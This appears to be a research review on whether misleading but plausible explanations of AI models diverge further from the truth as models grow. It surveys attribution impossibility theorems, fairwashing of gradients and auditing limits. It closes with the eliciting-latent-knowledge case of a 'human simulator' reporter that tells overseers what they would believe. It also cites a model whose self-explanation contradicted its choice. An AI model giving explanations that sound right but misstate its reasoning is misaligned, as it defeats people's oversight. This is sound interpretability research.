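# How far a misleading explanation of an AI model can stray from the true one, and whether the distance grows with the model

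## What is being compared, and what "plausible" and "misleading" mean

An explanation of an AI model is an account of how the model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Most current models come without one. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on millions or billions of learned numbers, called parameters, and an engineer who reads these numbers learns almost nothing about why the network refused a loan. The field that tries to produce explanations is called explainable AI or interpretability. Developers use explanations to find faults, doctors and judges use them to decide whether to follow a model's recommendation, and regulators use them to look for discrimination.

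A false explanation can also fit a model's behaviour, meaning the pattern of inputs and outputs that the explanation has to cover. Someone who checks it against a sample of outputs may find nothing wrong. The question is how far an explanation can be from the truth and still pass the checks people apply, and whether that distance is greater for larger models. No one appears to have measured the distance as a whole at several model sizes, and the partial evidence comes from lines of research that use the same words in different senses.

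### Four kinds of explanation

- A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, put one into words: Mr Smith's low income was relevant to the refusal of his loan.
- A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short rule list, that someone offers as an explanation of a complex one. In a rule list for a bail model by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, one rule labels a defendant on a felony charge risky if he or she has an earlier arrest and has missed a court date.
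- A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a behaviour. An example would be a handful of units that find a name early in a sentence and copy it to the end.
- A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, imagine a model that rates the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative and names "boring" as the word that mattered.

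### Faithful, plausible, misleading

Much later work relies on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Neither guarantees the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation were false and implausible, the judge would at least have reason to doubt it. Because the judge's belief has legal consequences, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful "may be the worst-case scenario".

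They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users of that system would do better at their task, because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, yet no highlight has anything to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness: a person who could tell whether the explanation was true would not need it. (Models with a mechanism that researchers built in by hand are a partial exception.)

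From here on, a plausible explanation is one that a given reader or test accepts, and the test may be an automatic score. A misleading explanation is plausible and unfaithful. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, instead call an explanation misleading when it is plausible and the model's prediction is wrong. But an explanation can faithfully describe how a model made a mistake, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. If that explanation is also plausible, it is misleading only in Jin and colleagues' sense.

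### The gap

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. They ask for a graded measure instead, and a distance is one.

Let $E$ be the set of explanations that someone might offer, for instance all lists of up to five rules, and let $e$ be any member of it. Let $e^*$ be the faithful explanation. The acceptance test is the check that an explanation must pass to count as plausible; $s(e)$ is the score of $e$ on that test and $\tau$ is the pass mark. Finally, $d(e, e^*)$ is the distance between the explanation and the truth. The gap is

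$$G = \max_{e \in E,\ s(e) \ge \tau} d(e, e^*)$$

G is the distance between the true explanation and the worst accepted explanation, which is the one furthest from the truth among all those that pass. A stricter pass mark removes candidates, so it can lower G but never raise it. A richer set of possible explanations can add candidates, so it can only raise G or leave it unchanged. If G is zero, every explanation that passes agrees with the true one, so the truth is identifiable from the test.

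The closest published definition to this one is Lakkaraju and Bastani's. They treat the reader as a function that returns 1 if she trusts the model after seeing the explanation and 0 if she does not, and they assume that a correct answer exists. An explanation misleads when her answer differs from the correct one. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) also uses the name "explanation gap", but for a different quantity, the discrepancy between explanations of a surrogate and explanations of the original model.

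### A loan model and three distances

Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants by postcode alone, but someone explains that it rejects people with low incomes. People with low incomes mostly live in the rejected postcodes, so this income rule reproduces 95 of 100 past decisions. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a surrogate model gives the same output as the model it explains. The income rule's fidelity is therefore 0.95, and it passes any fidelity test that requires 0.95 or less. But if the next 20 applicants are well-paid people in rejected postcodes and badly paid people in accepted ones, the income rule gets all 20 decisions wrong.

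The two rules disagree exactly when an applicant's postcode and income disagree, so the false explanation's error in any group equals the share of such applicants. That share is 5 per cent among the past cases and 100 per cent among the 20. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a more general result, that a modest shift of weight towards a rare region where a simplified explanation is wrong will expose its hidden error and leave the original model's performance intact. The five misses among the past cases were already such a region, and a reader who had examined them instead of only counting them could have caught the mistake.

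How far is "it rejects low incomes" from "it rejects certain postcodes"? That depends on what one compares.

Distance in stated content measures how much the content of the two explanations differs. If one lists only income and the other only postcode, they share nothing, and the distance is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues list the usual measures, which are overlap and correlation between sets of important features. Researchers normally use them to compare a machine's explanation with a person's, but the same calculation works equally well for comparing it with the true explanation.

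Distance in predictions on new inputs is the share of those inputs on which someone relying on the explanation would predict the model wrongly. Here it is 0.05 or 1, depending on who applies next. For self-explanations, the corresponding measure is simulatability gain, which is how much an explanation improves a reader's predictions of the model's behaviour on related inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an example of what it calls highly misleading unfaithfulness. GPT-5.2 explained its choice in a question about pedestrians, but when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve, contradicting its explanation.

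The distance that matters most in practice may be the difference between the decisions people make after hearing each explanation. An applicant who is told the reason was income looks for better-paid work, while one who is told it was postcode moves house or complains. A regulator might clear the model in the first case and open an inquiry in the second.

One of these distances can be zero while another is large. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features that always have equal values, one that the reader wants the model to use and one that she considers off limits. The model uses the forbidden feature, but the permitted one appears in the explanation. The model and the explanation agree on every case that can occur in the data, so fidelity is perfect, but by their estimate of how readers decide, the reader still reaches the wrong verdict on whether to trust the model. Similarly,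 if nobody in the bank's population had combined a good income with a bad postcode, or the reverse, no sample of ordinary applicants would have revealed that the rule was false.

### What the size of the gap depends on

The value of G depends on the choice of distance, language of explanations, acceptance test and reader.

If the language contains only income and age, it cannot express the postcode rule, and the faithful explanation lies outside $E$. Bordt and colleagues raise a deeper problem, arguing that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its output, even when reasons are stated in terms of the model's own inputs. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution algorithms, rest on different ideas of influence. LIME looks at how the output changes close to the case in question, and SHAP compares the case with a reference population. When Bordt and colleagues applied four algorithms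 to the same model's prediction for the same person, they got markedly different scores. For feature attributions, one therefore has to stipulate which notion of influence defines $e^*$, and any measured gap is relative to that choice. A rule that someone deliberately built into a model is a much more secure basis for $e^*$.

Acceptance tests vary a good deal. In Lakkaraju and Bastani, an explanation must reach a minimum fidelity, include the features the reader expects, and omit those she thinks improper. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025), on the reasoning of small language models, calls an explanation hallucinated if it scores at least 4 for plausibility and at most 2 for faithfulness. This rule gives the number of bad explanations but doesn't measure how bad the worst one is.

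The test and the distance can also apply to different levels of the same model. For mechanistic explanations, such as circuits, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines one tolerance for the match between overall behaviours and a separate one that every component must meet. A circuit could meet the first while its account of the components is wrong. The measures also differ by kind of explanation. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), researchers generally judge surrogates by approximation error, but attributions by how the output changes when they perturb the high-scoring inputs. A gap of 0.3 for rule lists is therefore not necessarily comparable to a gap of 0.3 for attributions.

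Even a faithful explanation can mislead if the reader infers the wrong thing from it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines models in which one component selects words from a text and a second component predicts from those words alone. The selected words are faithful by construction, since the second component has no other input. But the first component could encode the answer in the pattern of selection, for example by selecting words at the start of the text for one class and at the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier on the pattern alone, and for one model on the IMDB film reviews it recovered 69 per cent of the model's decisions, against 50 per cent for guessing. They note that this does not prove the second component uses the pattern, but a reader who takes the selected words as the reasons for the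 prediction may be wrong. *State over Tokens* (2025) raises the same worry about the reasoning text of language models, whose meaning for a human reader need not match its function in the computation.

### Accident, intent and the worst case

Some explanations mislead by accident, because a method simplified badly or two features happened to be correlated. Others mislead because someone looked for an explanation that would mislead. Bordt and colleagues tie the difference to incentives. In cooperative settings, such as debugging, the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing. In adversarial settings, such as a refused loan, the bank wants its decision to be hard to contest, and it can choose an explanation that serves this aim without lying. On a public dataset of German credit applicants with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations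 for each person (statements such as "with 10,000 euros more income you would have received the loan"), from which the bank can pick the one it prefers.

In a middle case, nobody intends to deceive. Jin and colleagues imagine a developer choosing between otherwise similar explanation methods and picking the one doctors find most convincing. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time and the chosen method raises the doctors' acceptance rate by 5 percentage points, a tenth of the extra acceptances are errors, so doctors accept wrong predictions in another 0.5 per cent of cases. These figures concern wrong predictions rather than unfaithful explanations, but the same selection pressure acts on both.

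G is a maximum, so it describes what an unlimited search for a misleading explanation could achieve. The typical case, an average over the explanations that some method produces, may be far smaller. Experiments with ordinary explanations or deliberate attacks can therefore only give a lower bound on G, since a better attack might exist. An upper bound requires a proof or a check of every possible explanation.

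*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses "worst case" in a different sense. It contrasts a fixed explanation's expected error, averaged over inputs, with its worst-case error, the largest on any single input. G instead takes the maximum over explanations. If even one well-paid person lives in a rejected postcode, the income rule has a worst-case error of 1 in Rao's sense, but that alone does not determine whether another accepted explanation is worse.

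### Distance from which truth?

A complete account of a large model would be too long for anyone to use, and every short account leaves something out. Rao makes this exact with Kolmogorov complexity, $K(g)$, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a function $g$. For a model $f$ and a length limit $k$, he defines

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{K(g) \le k} \mathcal{E}(f, g)$$

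where $\mathcal{E}$ is the error of $g$ as a stand-in for $f$. This is the smallest error that any explanation within the limit can achieve. An honest author working at that length cannot do better.

$e^*$ could be the full truth or the best explanation of a fixed length, and the choice affects what a growing distance would mean. Suppose one model relies on 300 features, its successor relies on 600, and readers will only read about three. Every three-feature explanation of the successor, even the best honest one, may be further from the full truth, while the distance between the best honest one and the worst accepted one stays the same. Larger models would then be harder to summarise but no easier to lie about. Measuring only the distance from the full truth cannot distinguish these two effects.

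### What it means for a model to grow

"Model complexity" has at least four meanings in this literature. The number of parameters is the easiest to look up but perhaps the least informative. A network with a billion parameters could have learned only the bank's postcode rule, and a one-line explanation would then be complete. Kolmogorov complexity would be low for that rule, but no general procedure can compute it. Input dimension, the number of separate quantities the model receives, bears more directly on the gap because more inputs mean more features that can stand in for one another. Bordt and colleagues attribute much of the ambiguity of explanations to input dimension. The number of tasks a model performs matters for explaining the whole model, but much less for explaining one behaviour.

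Capability, meaning how well a model does on difficult tasks, tends to rise with size. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds that faithfulness stops tracking size past a modest level of capability. Capability affects self-explanations in two ways, because the model being explained also writes the explanation.

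## Theorems on how much an accepted explanation leaves open

Most published proofs that bear on the gap concern feature attributions and other local explanations, which explain a single decision. Most work by constructing two models that behave differently but receive the same explanation, or two that behave identically on the data but receive very different explanations. Proofs that put an upper limit on the gap are rarer and need stronger assumptions.

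### One attribution, two opposite behaviours

Suppose a loan applicant learns that her income has an attribution of 0.5 and wants to know whether earning more would help her. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that she cannot in general work this out from SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference input to her application.

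Both methods are linear and complete. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over a reference population, which researchers call the baseline. With $\Phi_j$ for the attribution of feature $j$ and $\mu$ for the baseline,

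$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

If income is the only feature, completeness alone fixes its attribution. Put income on a scale from −1 to 1, spread the baseline population evenly over that scale, and place the applicant at 0.5. Now compare two models:

$$f_A(x)=x,\qquad f_B(x)=\begin{cases}1+3x & \text{if } x<0\\ 1-x & \text{if } x\ge 0\end{cases}$$

Both functions give her an output of 0.5 and have an average output of 0, so her income gets an attribution of 0.5 in each. But a rise in income raises her output under $f_A$ and lowers it under $f_B$. The attribution can also change while $f_B$ stays the same around her. If the left-hand line starts at height $a$ instead of −2 and still ends at 1, the attribution at 0.5 becomes $-a/4$, which can be any number.

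Bilodeau and colleagues prove the same for any number of features under two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the case, with some of the baseline population outside the neighbourhood that the reader asks about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition if they use ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. If both assumptions hold, then for every attribution and every local behaviour there is a model that has both. As in the example, the proof keeps the model fixed near the applicant and changes it further away until the sum reaches the required value.

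They state the consequence as a statistical test. A reader sees only the attribution and must decide between two behaviours, say "increasing" and "decreasing". Her specificity is the probability, in the worst case over models, that she sticks with "increasing" when it is true. Her sensitivity is the corresponding probability that she picks "decreasing" when that is true. Whatever rule she uses,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

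and she could do as well by tossing a coin.

The value she received, 0.5, is correct by the method's own definition. But if an account of the model only has to be consistent with that attribution, "more income helps" and "more income hurts" are both acceptable, and their predictions differ as much as possible. People do infer a feature's effect from its attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which the researchers took near-zero Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP computes) to mean that a criterion had no effect on survival.

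The gradient, which is the model's slope at the point in question, does better. A reader who knows the gradient can always tell whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood of that point. The gradient uses no baseline, so changing the model far from the point does not affect it.

### Directions the data do not occupy

Gradients have a different weakness: they can change without any decision changing. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a sexist bank. The bank's model is a weighted sum of gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is 0.4 times income for everybody. It also adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the sum. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes.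 But the gradient goes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender now looks irrelevant.

The general theorem assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions inside a space of $D$ inputs, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. Machine-learning researchers call such a surface the data manifold. Photographs are the usual example, because almost all arrangements of pixels look like static and real pictures vary in far fewer ways. Take any classifier $g$ with bounded slopes and any target explanation $h^t$. Then there is another classifier $\tilde g$ that gives exactly the same output as $g$ everywhere on the surface, and whose gradient $h_{\tilde g}$ satisfies

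$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_{\tilde g}(x)_i - h^t(x)_i\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

at every point of the surface, once one has rescaled the explanations so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in size.

The proof splits the directions at a data point into $d$ that run along the surface and $D-d$ that leave it. Two models that agree on the surface must have the same slopes along it. Anders and colleagues extend a standard lemma of differential geometry to show that one can choose the slopes in the other $D-d$ directions freely and still get a smooth function that agrees with the original on the surface. Only the $d$ directions along the surface contribute error, and each contributes at most 1.

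If images of 1,000 pixels varied in only 20 independent ways, the bound would be 0.02. But the bound is an average over inputs, so a manipulated explanation could still differ greatly from its target on a few pixels, which might be the ones a reader cares about.

The acceptance test in this theorem is agreement with the original model on all data, including data that nobody has collected yet. The explanations can differ by almost any amount in what they state, while the predictions on ordinary inputs are identical. Lakkaraju and Bastani's two features with equal values are a simple case of this. The bank's new gradient also correctly describes the new model, whose output would jump if someone's income rose and her taxes did not. It misleads because readers take it to describe how the bank treats applicants, and no applicant is in that position.

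Anders and colleagues propose to keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the data surface. Any two models that agree on the data then have identical explanations, so this particular trick stops working. But this requires estimating the surface. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, that took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe the step as computationally intensive and challenging for larger images.

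The freedom depends on how many input directions the data leave empty. That number grows when engineers add redundant inputs, and the number of parameters in the model does not appear in the bound. Correlated inputs cause trouble even when nobody manipulates anything. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that, because different models can fit the same data about equally well, no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once ("complete" here is a property of rankings, not the summing rule above).

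### Curvature as a ceiling

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, alter the input and leave the model unchanged. They found barely visible changes to photographs that left the network's output almost constant but turned its explanation into a different picture. They also proved a limit on how much such changes can alter the explanation.

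All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface is nearly flat, the perpendicular direction hardly changes as one moves along it. If it is sharply curved, a small step can swing the gradient round. Let $h$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs with the same output, and let $d_g$ be the length of the shortest path between them on the surface. Then

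$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p,p_0) \le \beta C\, d_g(p,p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood. The theorem requires that the gradient never gets shorter than some positive length $c$ and that the units are softplus units, a smoothed form of ReLU with a sharpness $\beta$. The proof adds up the turning: on each short stretch of the path the gradient can turn by at most the curvature times the length of the stretch.

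This is the kind of upper bound that G requires, but it covers only a narrow class of candidates, the gradients at nearby inputs with the same output. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the bound is useful only when curvature times distance is below 2. For a ReLU network the bound is useless, because the surface has kinks where the curvature is infinite.

The constant $C$ is a sum of products of the sizes of the layers' weights, divided by $c$. If every layer had size 2, each extra layer would roughly quadruple the sum. This growth loosens the upper bound, but it doesn't show that explanations of deeper networks actually move further, and the theorem gives no lower bound on curvature. Whether complexity makes networks easier to misexplain needs separate arguments.

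The theorem suggests a remedy, since a smaller $\beta$ lowers the ceiling. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the network for its predictions but compute the explanation from a copy with softplus units and a $\beta$ of around 1. For a network with one layer, they prove that this is the same as averaging the ordinary gradient over random noise in the input. SmoothGrad, an older method, approximates such an average with 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input, while their method needs a single pass. Attackers who knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed explanation were still much less successful.

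After smoothing, the explanation describes the smoothed copy of the network rather than the original. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* measures how much of an explanation's variation over an image is fine-grained, and finds that this share is larger in networks with sharper units on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet. Getting a readable picture from a sharper network requires removing more detail, which widens the gap between copy and original. Smoothing after training therefore makes an explanation harder to manipulate but moves even an unmanipulated explanation away from the model. Training the network with smooth units from the start avoids much of this, if the developer is willing to use a different network.

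### Whether an explanation rules anything out

Another way to judge how much an explanation leaves open is to consider all the models that would have produced the same one. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) imagine a reader who knows that the model $f$ belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as decision trees with at most three levels. She sees the output at a point $x_0$, which leaves the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ of functions in $\mathcal{F}$ with that output. Then she gets an explanation, which leaves the smaller set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ of functions that also have that explanation.

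Both sets are usually infinite, so counting their members is no help. Instead they use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Draw $n$ data points, give each a random label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1, and see how closely the best function in the class can match the labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\, g(x_i)$$

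An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$. Ruling out a few odd functions is not enough.

For linear functions, the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be, because the output and gradient at $x_0$ together determine the function. But if the functions may wiggle around a straight line by some amount $\varepsilon$, the gradient is uninformative however small $\varepsilon$ is, because it may reflect only the wiggle at $x_0$. It is also uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions and for polynomials of unlimited degree. For differentiable functions, the proof starts with the function in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ that best fits the random labels. One can then give it any gradient at $x_0$ by changing it only in a neighbourhood too small to contain any data points, which doesn't affect the fit.

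SHAP uses the model's outputs over a much larger region, but it also fails on decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's overall average and its values at points that share at least one coordinate with $x_0$, and a deep tree can fit any sample inside leaves too small to contain such points. The result holds even for sums of deep one-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution at $x_0$ exactly. An anchor is a rule such as "anyone aged over 30 with an income above 40,000 gets the same decision", and it is perfect if it has no exceptions. Anchors also fail on deep trees unless they are perfect.

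Günther and colleagues also prove when explanations succeed:

- Gradients are informative if the slopes are bounded and can change only at a bounded rate. Bounded slopes alone do not suffice, so curvature matters again.
- SHAP values are informative on trees of limited depth, provided that $n$ is large enough.
- Counterfactual explanations are informative if a small change in the input can only cause a proportionately small change in the output.

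The provider can also keep the model unchanged and publish more information with each gradient. A gradient is informative for every differentiable function with bounded slopes if it comes with a radius and a guaranteed limit on how fast gradients change within that radius. This seems to me the most practical of the proposals, but someone has to check the guarantee.

The definition counts any drop in complexity as informative, however small, so the positive results do not quantify G. The negative results are more useful because they show that the functions consistent with the explanation can fit noise just as well as the functions that were possible before it. In those cases, the reader's worst case is unchanged even if the explanation is entirely true.

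### How many cases an outside auditor needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider a regulator or a group of applicants who do not trust the bank. These auditors pool $n$ randomly drawn cases, each with the bank's decision and its explanation, but can't choose inputs or look inside the model.

A local explanation in this framework is a region around the case together with a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions inside the region. LIME, gradients and anchors fit this description, but SHAP does not. The auditor fixes a tolerable error rate $\gamma$ and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose rule has an error rate above $\gamma$ inside its own region. How hard this is depends mainly on the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any of the regions contains.

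The lower bound holds for nearly every data distribution and every auditing procedure. Let $\epsilon$ be the larger of the auditor's two tolerances, one for the threshold $\gamma$ and one for the estimate, with both below 1/48, and let $\gamma$ be below 1/3. Then some model and some set of explanations with locality $\lambda$ will defeat the procedure with probability at least 1/3 whenever

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

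where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. The explanations can be as simple as a box within which the rule predicts a single outcome. Conversely, there is a procedure that succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so the dependence on $\lambda$ is nearly exact.

To check a rule, an auditor needs to see other cases in its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models for which a handful of cases in a region gives no information about whether the rule there is accurate, so combining a few cases from each of many regions doesn't help the auditor.

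The regions can be very small when the data have many dimensions. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. At any point of the outer sphere, a linear explanation on a ball-shaped region either errs on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. That limit is 1 case in 19,683 with 10 dimensions and 1 in 1.16 billion with 20. With 20 dimensions, the auditor would need more than a billion applicants to expect one inside the region.

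The regulator's sample doesn't grow with the dimension, so its test gets weaker as the dimension increases, and G may rise. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that even a successful audit isn't enough for trust, because a rule may match the model's decisions locally and still mislead in some other way.

The spheres in their example fill all but one of the $d$ dimensions, so the auditor's difficulty comes from directions that the data occupy. In Anders and colleagues' theorem, the bank could change its gradient because the data left some directions empty. Data that vary in only a few directions would presumably make audits easier and the gradient manipulation more powerful, so "high-dimensional" is too vague a description to predict either effect. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the regions to be tiny for real images, but they infer this from what published explanations look like and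 do not measure $\lambda$. They think anchors can be both useful and auditable for tables with few columns.

### Existence, frequency and cost

Apart from the curvature bound and Günther and colleagues' positive results, these theorems show only that a bad case exists. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof relies on a model that bends in a particular way far from the applicant, and it doesn't imply that training produces such models.

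They looked separately at how often the methods fail. For the family of functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, any complete and linear method gives the wrong sign for the slope at $x=1$ in 25 to 50 per cent of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could identify if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On the five tabular datasets, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, perhaps because the trained models were simple. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing.

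I would take the tabular results more seriously than the image results, because each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, and few people use an explanation of a photograph to learn about one pixel. Still, the failure clearly occurs beyond artificial functions. For circuits, exhaustive counts in small networks give frequencies, which these theorems cannot.

The effort needed to find a misleading explanation also varies. The bank with the tax feature can find one with a line of algebra, but Anders and colleagues have no formula for a deep network and must train the manipulated model. In Bilodeau and colleagues' setting there is no adversary, and the reader misleads herself by inferring too much.

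She could also skip the explanation and query the model directly. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ times any change in the input, and she wants to know whether it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when one feature moves by up to $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with $n$ random queries she never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability at least

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

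With $L=1$, an effect of 1 per cent and a change of 5 per cent, five queries give her a 92 per cent chance. For ten features at once, they give a figure of roughly 20,000 queries, which grows exponentially with the number of features. They show that no method can do much better in the worst case. Querying the model removes the ambiguity for a narrow question, but only for someone with access to it. Neither the applicant nor Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor has that access.

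The impossibility theorems apply in full once a network is flexible enough to bend in the required way, and making it a thousand times larger does not worsen the result. Moderately sized networks are already flexible enough. If the gap between the misleading explanation and the true one keeps growing with the model beyond that point, the cause must be something these proofs hold fixed, such as the number of inputs, the curvature that training actually produces, or the length of explanation that people are willing to read.

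## Arguments for and against the distance growing with the model

Larger models may be easier to misexplain because their internal concepts take longer to put into human terms. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked this argument out in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

### A reporter that translates and a reporter that imitates

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, is a network that takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. Some plans end with the diamond gone and the camera tampered with so that it still shows the diamond in place. If the predictor forecasts that footage correctly, its internal state presumably contains information about the tampering. Engineers therefore add a reporter, which reads the internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond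 in the room?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Two very different reporters would get every training question right. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into human terms. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled. In those cases the translator's answer is faithful and the simulator's is merely plausible, since answers are accepted if they agree with those that people are confident about. If people mislabel a training scene, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it reproduces their mistake.

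The training answers can't separate the simulator from the translator, so Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complexity. The simulator must contain a person's whole picture of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it. The translator only needs to specify how the predictor represents each human concept, so for a small predictor it is probably simpler, and the penalty would select it. But the translator's complexity depends on the predictor and has no obvious upper limit, whereas the simulator's depends on the person. Counting the people in a room is easy for a translator if the predictor represents solid bodies, harder if it represents molecules, and harder still if it represents atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic and that the progression could not continue for ever, because the physical world has finite complexity.

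Let $T(n)$ be the complexity of the translator for a predictor of size $n$, and $H(n)$ that of the simulator. With equal accuracy, the penalty selects the simulator as soon as $H(n) < T(n)$. For this to happen as models grow, several things must be true:

- People cannot label the cases in which the two reporters differ.
- $T$ keeps rising with the predictor.
- $H$ stays fixed, or at least rises more slowly than $T$.
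- Training favours the simpler of two equally accurate reporters.

Even then, the conclusion is only that training will produce the misleading reporter, not how far apart the two reporters are. One could measure that distance as the share of questions on which they disagree. The share grows with the model only if larger models foresee more events that people would misjudge. This is plausible, since a more capable planner can find subtler ways to tamper with a camera, but it is an additional assumption.

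Christiano and colleagues propose a training method and then look for any consistent scenario in which it fails, however unlikely, so the argument also isn't a forecast. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that some method works in every consistent scenario.

### Whether imitation stays cheap

An early objection was that $H$ would not stay fixed. The people who label the training data would have AI assistants, and a developer who uses more computing power for the predictor can also use more for the assistants. The simulator would then have to imitate an assisted person, who knows more each time the predictor grows.

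Christiano agreed that this applies to some extent, but gave two reasons why complexity might still favour the simulator. He thought there might be a fixed limit to the complexity of the best account people can reach by doing science. He also pictured the assistants as sharing most of their parameters with the predictor, so the simulator could reuse them and would need little description of its own. He did not hold either view strongly. The disagreement depends on whether $T$ or $H$ grows faster, and nobody can answer that from first principles.

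Penalising computation time instead of complexity looks more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to reason through a person's whole understanding of the scene, whereas the translator might only need to look something up. Looking something up may also take a lot of computation if the predictor has 10 trillion internal variables, but the translator can reuse the results of reasoning the predictor has already done. This saving may increase with the size of the predictor, so under this penalty a larger predictor could favour the honest translator.

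Training can still favor the simulator if the training questions require little reasoning from a person, because the simulator's running time is then constant. Harder questions don't necessarily help, since some, such as decoding an encrypted message, would be equally hard for both reporters. Developers would need questions that are slow to answer by imitation but quick to answer by translation. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists, and they found this approach more hopeful than their other proposals.

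Christiano and colleagues also consider checking the reporter's answers against each other. A person comparing two nearly identical scenes may notice that the answers mention tampering only in the scene where it is visible. A misleading reporter would then have to give consistent answers across many scenes. They suspect that a consistent set of false answers always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would identify the truth. They add that the effort of finding such a set may depend mostly on what people can check and hardly at all on the size of the predictor. If so, the simulator regains its advantage for large enough models, although they call this argument far from conclusive.

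### Answers that depend on the model without describing it

Several entrants in a prize competition that drew 197 proposals suggested a test that requires the answers to change when the model's internal state changes, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge). If two situations produce identical footage, but the diamond is in place in one and stolen in the other, the human simulator gives the same answer in both. Rewarding answers that change with the model's internal state should therefore favour the translator.

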